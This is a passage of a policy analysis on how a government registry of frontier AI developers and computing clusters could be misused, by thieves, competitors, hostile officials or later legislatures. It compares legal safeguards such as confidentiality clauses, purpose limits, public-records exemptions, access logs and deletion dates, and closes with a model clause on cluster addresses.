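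*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics including Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School, who sees "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who objects to its lack of consistent rules. They have a good case about the process, since a company had no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal. But OpenAI's July disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in showed that the security concern was reasonable.

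No official misused registry data in any of these events. The United States had no federal AI registry, and the officials involved relied on a contract, a procurement law, export controls and a request. But the events of 2026 show how easily disclosure can become a requirement to get permission. OpenAI previewed a model and ended up submitting its customers' names for approval. China's regulator made a similar change more formally when it moved its filings from after launch to before.

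### What a register of models and sites would add

**Sabotage and theft.** A saboteur can already find many large data centers on a public map. The map is less useful to a thief who wants Halden's weights, because it doesn't show that Halden rents chips from Corrie Hosting in Ohio, when Halden's next training run will finish, or how Corrie guards the building. Each company now keeps such facts on its own systems, so a thief who wants them for Halden and its competitors has to break in several times. A registry could put them all in one place. The most dangerous entries would combine location, tenant and security measures, much as the chemical files did.

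**Seizing or allocating computing power.** To use Title I on data centers, officials would need to know who has suitable chips and what they are doing with them. If the Pentagon wanted 100,000 H100s for three months, an official with a facility register could pick out six sites the size of Corrie's and see which tenants would have to leave. Without a register, the official would first have to question operators. Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, although two administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Few people would object to similar orders in a real war, but an official could also use the register to choose Halden's chips because Halden had criticized the president, and then cite military need.

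**Favoritism among competitors.** An official who could see every developer's planned runs and release dates would know when a slow reply would hurt Halden most, and could also pass the dates to a competitor the official favored. Delays are expensive in this industry. If Halden earned $500 million a year from one model, 18 days offline would cost it about $25 million in sales, and some customers wouldn't come back.

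The June events raised this suspicion but didn't confirm it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Members of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". OpenAI's model also faced limits two weeks later, which is some evidence against favoritism, although OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order.

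**Pressure over what models say.** Officials could use registry fields about a model's answers, or any power to suspend an entry, to pressure a company to change those answers. A list of owners and chips would give them almost no help. If Halden had to report how often its model refuses political questions, an official could compare the rate with other companies' and ask Halden to explain it. If the same official could suspend the model, a phone call to Halden might be enough to change the model's answers about an election. The Pentagon dispute was mainly about how the military could use Claude, not about Claude's opinions. But the California ruling that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them suggests that a company's own speech can also put it at risk.

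### How likely is misuse?

The historical cases can't be used to estimate how often registers are misused, because historians and reporters look for registers that went wrong and overlook those that officials have used properly for decades. Several of the uses described above were also harmless or even helpful, such as the mailing of war bond posters.

Officials have also often refused to share records. In 1930 the Census Bureau declined to give another department a list of women in Rochester, New York, and the Attorney General backed the refusal. When a congressional committee threatened to subpoena carmakers' data in the 1920s, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics reportedly answered that he would burn the records first. These refusals depended a good deal on who held the job, and the administration replaced Austin after he refused.

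An AI registry would probably be more tempting to repurpose than most registries, because it would have only a few dozen important entries, each about a company or site with military value, and the companies are already in regular conflict with the government. Over 20 years, some reuse by another agency seems more likely than not, though most of it would probably be routine. Serious misuse is less likely in any given year. The danger would be greatest during a war or a dispute between a president and a particular developer, when a company would also be least able to resist.

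### Could the government find out anyway?

The best counterargument to these concerns is that a determined government doesn't need a registry. It can subpoena companies, use section 705 or look at satellite images. The Commerce Department didn't need a registry to find Anthropic in June, and the Pentagon was already an Anthropic customer. Kenneth Prewitt, a former census director, has similarly noted that credit card companies and even electronic tollbooths now hold better surveillance data on people than the census does.

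How good this reply is depends on the information. The judgments below assume a confidential registry.

| Information | How officials could get it without a registry | What a registry adds for someone misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of leading developers | News reports and company filings | Almost nothing |
| Location and power of the largest sites | Satellite images, permits and utilities | Little, except for sites outsiders haven't found |
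| Test scores of released models | Running the tests themselves | Little |
| Tenants and the chips they rent | Questioning each operator | A lot |
| Planned training runs and unreleased models | Questioning each developer, if officials know what to ask | A lot |
| Security measures | Inspections or questions to each company | A lot, especially for thieves |

Even where officials could get company information, the effort of obtaining it can protect companies. After the wartime provision lapsed, the Munitions Board wanted confidential manufacturing data and had to accept an arrangement requiring each firm to waive its rights first. In 1953 the Federal Trade Commission complained that it had legal authority to demand the same facts companies gave the Census Bureau, but that the bureau's refusal to share them left it duplicating the work or going without.

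A subpoena also gives Halden notice, so it can hire a lawyer, object that the request is too broad, or tell a member of Congress. If an official searches another agency's database instead, Halden may never find out. A complete list also lets officials compare all the companies before choosing a target, while a subpoena normally requires them to have one in mind.

The reply doesn't apply to thieves, who can't issue subpoenas, and it is only half right about powers. Officials got two models taken offline in June without any registry, but they relied on a reading of export law that a customer immediately challenged, and they abandoned that reading within three weeks. A registry law that let them suspend a model would give them a much stronger legal basis.

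Supporters of a registry undercut their own case if they argue that the government could easily learn everything on the form anyway, because there would then be little reason to make companies fill it in. The form is worth requiring because it collects tenants' names and planned training runs, but those are also the fields a later government could do the most with.

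## Limiting later use

A registry law can restrict what anyone does with the information it collects, including tenants' names and planned training runs. Drafters can choose from at least 11 safeguards, ranging from leaving a question off the form to letting the whole law expire. The right mix depends on which of four threats worries them most: a hacker who steals the data, a competitor who obtains some of it, a hostile official who uses it against a company, or a later legislature that rewrites the rules.

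### Confidentiality clauses and their exceptions

The most obvious American model is the confidentiality clause in section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Federal Register notice of the 2024 BIS proposal applied it to everything AI companies would have filed, including the location of their clusters. The clause, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, bars officials from publishing or disclosing an answer that a company asks them to keep confidential. A willful violation can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But the president can lift the protection by determining that "the withholding thereof is contrary to the interest of the national defense."

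That exception is wide because the Act defines national defense broadly, and the president doesn't have to invoke it personally. The survey rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security treat every answer as confidential, even if the company doesn't request it, but they let the under secretary who runs the bureau lift that confidentiality. In 2026 the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who also defended the export controls on Anthropic's models.

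The clause restricts only publication and disclosure, so BIS's own export-control officers could probably read Halden AI's answers without violating it. Whether BIS could pass them to another agency is less clear. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred officials from disclosing certain price-control data "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted the paragraph in 1992, probably as housekeeping, since the price-control office had closed decades earlier. Still, the surviving clause doesn't mention other agencies, and a government lawyer could cite the 1953 paragraph to argue that Congress bans sharing between agencies explicitly when it intends to.

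BIS also tells companies that their individual answers won't affect their eligibility for government funding. Halden would welcome that if it hoped to sell to the Pentagon. But the assurance appears in an introductory note, not in the regulation, so officials could leave it out of the next survey.

Newer laws can have even broader exceptions. One part of the U.S. Code protects what American investors tell the Treasury about certain deals with foreign technology companies, but officials may share it with other agencies and allied governments for national security purposes. They may also release it when disclosure is "determined to be in the national security interest", without having to show that secrecy would do any harm.

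Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is stricter. It requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, and to delete data once it is "no longer needed for the purpose for which it was obtained". But it sets no deadline for deletion, so an authority that wants to keep the data also decides when it is no longer needed. The article also allows for "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings", for duties to provide information under national criminal law, and for sharing with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep the data confidential.

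### Stating what officials may not do

A purpose limit restricts what people may do with the data that confidentiality rules allow them to see. In its 2024 comments on the BIS proposal, OpenAI asked the bureau to use the reports for the "sole purpose" of ensuring and verifying "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," as quoted by Bullock.

That wording would probably keep the reports away from tax investigators. It would help much less in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A defense secretary who wanted to force a company to supply its model could say the aim was continuous availability, and that a model with the company's restrictions wasn't effective. OpenAI was right to ask for a single purpose, but this one is too broad to protect the company from the government's more aggressive uses of the DPA.

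A better clause would also list forbidden uses. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA) does this for federal statistics. If an agency collects data for exclusively statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality, its staff can't use the data for anything else. The act expressly rules out administrative, regulatory and law enforcement uses that affect a particular respondent. It also keeps the data out of public-records releases and punishes willful disclosure with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The main exception is for disclosures made "with the informed consent of the respondent".

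The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) suits a survey like the one the Energy Information Administration proposed for data centers. It is a poor fit for a safety registry, because it would bar officials from acting on what they learned about an individual company. If a company reported that it kept its model's weights on an unprotected server, officials could count the company in a statistical table but couldn't order it to fix the server.

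Drafters should also check whom a purpose limit binds. Under *Confidentiality of Information*, a U.S. Code section on nonproliferation aid, confidential material "shall be used by it only for the purpose of" the coordinating body's duties. "It" is the coordinating body, so this doesn't clearly restrict anyone who gets the material from that body. The law also permits public disclosure "to the extent required by law", so a later statute could require publication without amending this one.

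### The ban on a firearms registry

In 1986 Congress went further and banned a gun registry. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act bars new regulations under the main federal gun law from requiring dealers to send their sales records to a government facility or creating "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions".

Gun dealers keep the sales records. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the federal firearms bureau asks the manufacturer which wholesaler or dealer received it, then follows the chain until a dealer looks up the buyer. The act allows this tracing by preserving officials' authority to inquire into "the disposition of any firearm in the course of a criminal investigation."

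An AI law could treat tenants' names the same way. Corrie Hosting would keep a record of who rented its chips for five years, and officials would need a subpoena to ask about a particular period or tenant. A hostile official couldn't scan a national list for a target, and a hacker would have to break into each operator's systems. But officials would also find it harder to compare tenants' names with developers' reports, which is one of the best ways to catch a false filing.

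The ban hasn't kept the government from accumulating records. Dealers who go out of business must send their records to the firearms bureau, which held more than 900 million by late 2021. Most were scanned images that staff can't search by a buyer's name. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the bureau had consolidated some dealers' records despite a separate spending ban. The bureau had also kept some buyers' names longer than the two years its own policy allowed.

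Congress could repeal the 1986 ban on a federal gun registry with an ordinary law. The ban has lasted 40 years largely because millions of gun owners would object to its repeal. A rule protecting the customer lists of a few dozen data centers would have no comparable support.

### Public-records requests

The easiest way for a competitor to get Halden's filing would be to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For 45 years, many courts required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential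 at least when it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

Halden's training plans would pass that test easily. Corrie's address might not, if Corrie has a sign at the gate and gives the address to job applicants. The exemption also allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to, although a separate criminal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority.

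*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), a technology trade group's response to the BIS proposal, asked for an explicit exemption. Congress can provide one through Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that another statute protects. To qualify, a statute passed since late 2009 must cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number. A new statute that says only "this information is confidential" could therefore fail to secure the exemption.

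An older law on metal-casting research, *Protection of proprietary rights* in the U.S. Code, bans officials outright from disclosing the category of information in Exemption 4. A registry law could combine that ban with the required citation and name the protected fields to prevent arguments about Corrie's sign.

### Watching the people with access

**Criminal penalties.** A House bill to renew the DPA would raise the maximum fine for breaching section 705's confidentiality clause from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would also bar the president from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information. Penalties can deter an employee who might sell Halden's release dates, but not everyone. An Internal Revenue Service contractor who leaked Donald Trump's tax returns received five years in prison in 2024. Penalties are less likely to deter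 a senior official acting with the president's approval, because the same president's Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A private right to sue would help, since Halden wouldn't have to wait for prosecutors.

A statistical or technical agency, rather than the agency that enforces the law, could keep the registry's data and answer specific requests. An export officer who wanted a particular file would then have to explain why to someone in another department. McKernon and colleagues recommend that the government oversee a registry directly, with little outsourcing. A private custodian would be harder for officials to pressure, but it would give hackers one more organization to attack. A public custodian's independence depends on its head, whom a president may be able to replace, as happened at the Census Bureau in 1941.

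Basic security matters at least as much. The 2024 proposal would have had companies submit reports by email. CCIA asked BIS for a safer submission method, published security procedures, and a commitment to minimize the data it held.

Access logs that record who opened an entry, when and why can reveal both hackers and employees who look at entries out of curiosity, but they only help if someone outside the agency reads them. Tax law requires the IRS to account for many of its disclosures, and Congress's tax staff publish yearly totals. A registry could publish how many entries each agency opened.

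**Notice to the company.** The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 is a good model. When one federal agency passes a customer's bank records to another, it must normally tell the customer within 14 days, though a judge can allow a delay. The act protects individuals and small partnerships but not corporations, so a registry law would have to give Halden the same right.

**Court review.** Court review before a disclosure can prevent it, whereas notice afterward only lets Halden complain. In the IRS case, the first ruling came months too late to prevent the disclosure. A statute could require officials to give a judge specific facts about each company whose entry they want, which would rule out a single request for the whole list. However, judges tend to defer to officials on national security, and they hear only the government's side if the company doesn't know about the request.

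### Barring retaliation

None of these rules would stop an official from threatening a company without using the information it reported. In March 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Act. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* reports that it would have prohibited federal agencies from retaliating against companies that sell AI and other emerging technology. According to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture* (2026), Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon could ignore Anthropic's advice or buy from someone else, but objected to punishing the company for insisting on safeguards. The amendment failed in committee on a party-line vote.

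Liccardo's distinction is sensible but hard to apply, since losing a contract can be a punishment or an ordinary purchasing decision. Halden would need evidence of motive, and officials rarely put a bad motive in writing. A registry law could make retaliation easier to prove by presuming it when an agency acts against a company soon after the company challenges a data request. The agency could rebut the presumption by showing that it had another reason.

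The House bill on the DPA would instead limit the power behind such threats. It would confine priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, and would normally cap government control over the civilian distribution of any material at one year. Representative Warren Davidson also offered the bill's text as an addition to the annual defense bill, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The emergency requirement is weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens can be in force at once.

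### Scoring the safeguards

The scores below are judgments of how much each safeguard helps against each threat. A score of 0 means almost no help, 1 slight help, 2 substantial help and 3 nearly complete protection.

| Safeguard | Hacker | Competitor | Hostile official | Later legislature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting fewer fields | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Officials lack the fact when they need it |
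| Purpose limit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A vague purpose permits nearly anything |
| Bar on sharing between agencies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Doesn't restrain the agency that holds the data |
| Public-records exemption | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Doesn't stop leaks |
| Criminal penalties | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prosecutors may not act |
| Separate custodian | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A president may replace its head |
| Access logs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Useless if nobody reads them |
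| Notice to the company | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Often comes after the damage |
| Court review | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Judges often defer on security |
| Deletion dates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Current entries stay exposed |
| Expiry of the law | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Legislatures renew laws, and data can outlast them |

Adding up each row would be misleading, because a company needs protection from whichever threat it faces. The public-records exemption gets only two points in total, but without it a competitor might be able to get a company's reported information just by requesting it.

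### Why a later legislature is different

Officials have to obey a statute until the legislature changes it, but one Congress can't bind the next. If a registry law banned repeal of its confidentiality clause, or required a two-thirds vote to repeal it, a later Congress could still repeal the clause by a simple majority, and courts would apply the newer law.

Congress has loosened confidentiality rules even without a world war. In 2001, the Patriot Act let the Attorney General ask a judge for confidential records held by the federal education statistics agency if they were relevant to a terrorism investigation. Students and schools had answered the agency's surveys under a stricter rule.

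A company might win compensation for lost trade secrets, as the *Monsanto* case suggests, but a payment wouldn't make the information secret again.

Expiry dates help a little, because opponents of a law only have to block its renewal, but Congress usually renews laws that officials find useful. Eight days after the DPA would have lapsed without its latest extension, the Department of Energy announced plans to spend up to $150 million under it (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Expiry also doesn't remove data the government already has, as the break-in at the lapsed chemical security program showed.

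A later legislature can open any data the government still holds, but not data it never collected or has already destroyed. Legislators could still order Halden to file the missing data, but they would have to do it openly, and Halden could lobby, sue or stop the activity before the first report was due. They couldn't recover a past training plan if neither the government nor Halden still had a copy.

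A statute that sets a deletion date should also authorize the destruction of the records, because federal agencies generally can't destroy records without approval from the National Archives. The deletion requirement should cover backups, copies that other agencies received, and any spreadsheet that includes the same facts.

### What the safeguards cost

Deleting records can prevent legitimate uses, as federal gun checks show. Officials must now destroy identifying information about approved buyers within 24 hours. In 2002, when the FBI kept the records for up to 90 days, the GAO studied the likely effects of next-day deletion. Over six months, the FBI had used retained records to start recovering guns in 235 cases where it had approved a sale by mistake. It couldn't have done so in 228 of those cases under a next-day rule.

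Deleting entries from an AI registry would cause similar losses. If officials destroyed every training report after a year, they couldn't tell whether training compute had doubled since 2027 or whether Halden's estimates were always too low. Publishing national totals before each deletion would preserve the overall trend, but not individual companies' records. Some purposes, such as finding the company responsible for a past harm, also require old entries, so officials should keep a developer's name and address much longer than its training plans.

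Secrecy stops outsiders from checking the registry, as happened with the European data center figures. A broad public-records exemption could also hide the agency's own failures, such as officials never reading the reports or letting a favored company file late. The exemption should therefore cover the companies' answers but leave records of the agency's own performance open to requests, and the GAO should be able to read the whole file.

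A ban on sharing is most dangerous in an emergency. Suppose thieves steal Halden's model and run it on rented chips, and the registry's staff know the address of the building that houses them. If the staff need two days to get a judge's permission to tell the police, the thieves could copy the model to another country before the police arrived. Under foreign intelligence law, the Attorney General can approve surveillance at once in an emergency but must apply to a court within seven days. A registry law could similarly allow emergency sharing before a court application, with a shorter deadline for applying.

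### A model clause for cluster location

The hypothetical clause below covers one field, the address of a large computing cluster. "Agency" means the body that enforces the registry law, and "Custodian" means a separate office that stores the addresses.

> **Location of registered clusters**
>
> (a) The operator of a registered cluster shall file its street address with the Custodian. The filing shall not name any tenant or describe any security measure.
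>
> (b) The Custodian shall store addresses separately from all other registry records.
>
> (c) The Agency may use an address only to inspect that cluster or to check a report under this Act. No official may use it to allocate computing power or to decide on any contract, license or benefit.
>
> (d) The Custodian shall not give an address to anyone outside the Agency, except (1) under a court order based on specific facts about that cluster and a suspected crime; or (2) to an emergency official, if someone is running a stolen model there or an event there threatens death or serious injury. After an emergency disclosure, the Custodian shall seek a court's approval within three days. If the court refuses, the recipient shall destroy the address.
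>
> (e) The Custodian shall log each use and notify the operator within 30 days. A court may delay the notice for up to 90 days at a time.
>
> (f) Section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code, exempts these addresses from public disclosure.
>
> (g) The Custodian shall destroy an address and all copies within 90 days after the cluster closes or falls below the threshold, despite any other law on federal records. Each year, before destroying any addresses, the Custodian shall publish the national number of clusters and their total speed.
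>
> (h) Anyone who willfully violates this section faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. An operator may sue for damages.
>
> (i) This section expires five years after enactment. The Custodian shall then destroy all remaining addresses within 90 days.

A hacker who broke into the Custodian's system would get the current addresses, including some that aren't on any public map, which would help a saboteur. But the file wouldn't show how Corrie guards its building or that Halden rents chips there, so a thief who wanted Halden's model would still have to find out where to look.

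If a competitor filed a public-records request, the Custodian could refuse it under (f) without proving that Corrie kept its address private. The competitor could still photograph the building from the road. If one of the Custodian's employees sold the competitor the list, the employee would be committing a crime, and the log would help investigators identify who had opened it.

Suppose instead that a Pentagon official wanted a list of sites from which to take 100,000 chips. The Custodian would have to refuse, since (c) rules out allocation and (d) has no general exception for national security. The official could then use section 705 to question operators directly. That section's rules discourage officials from asking for facts another agency can already supply, but the official could argue that the ban on sharing made the registry's addresses unavailable. Questioning each operator would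 take longer, and Corrie would know about it.

The clause is weaker against a hostile official inside the Agency, who could send inspectors to Corrie every week and call each visit a check. The drafter could fix this by requiring a judge's approval for each inspection after the second in a year.

A later Congress could repeal (c), (d) and (g) in one sentence, and the government could immediately use every address still in the file. The government couldn't use the file to find clusters whose addresses the Custodian had already destroyed, or to connect any building to Halden.
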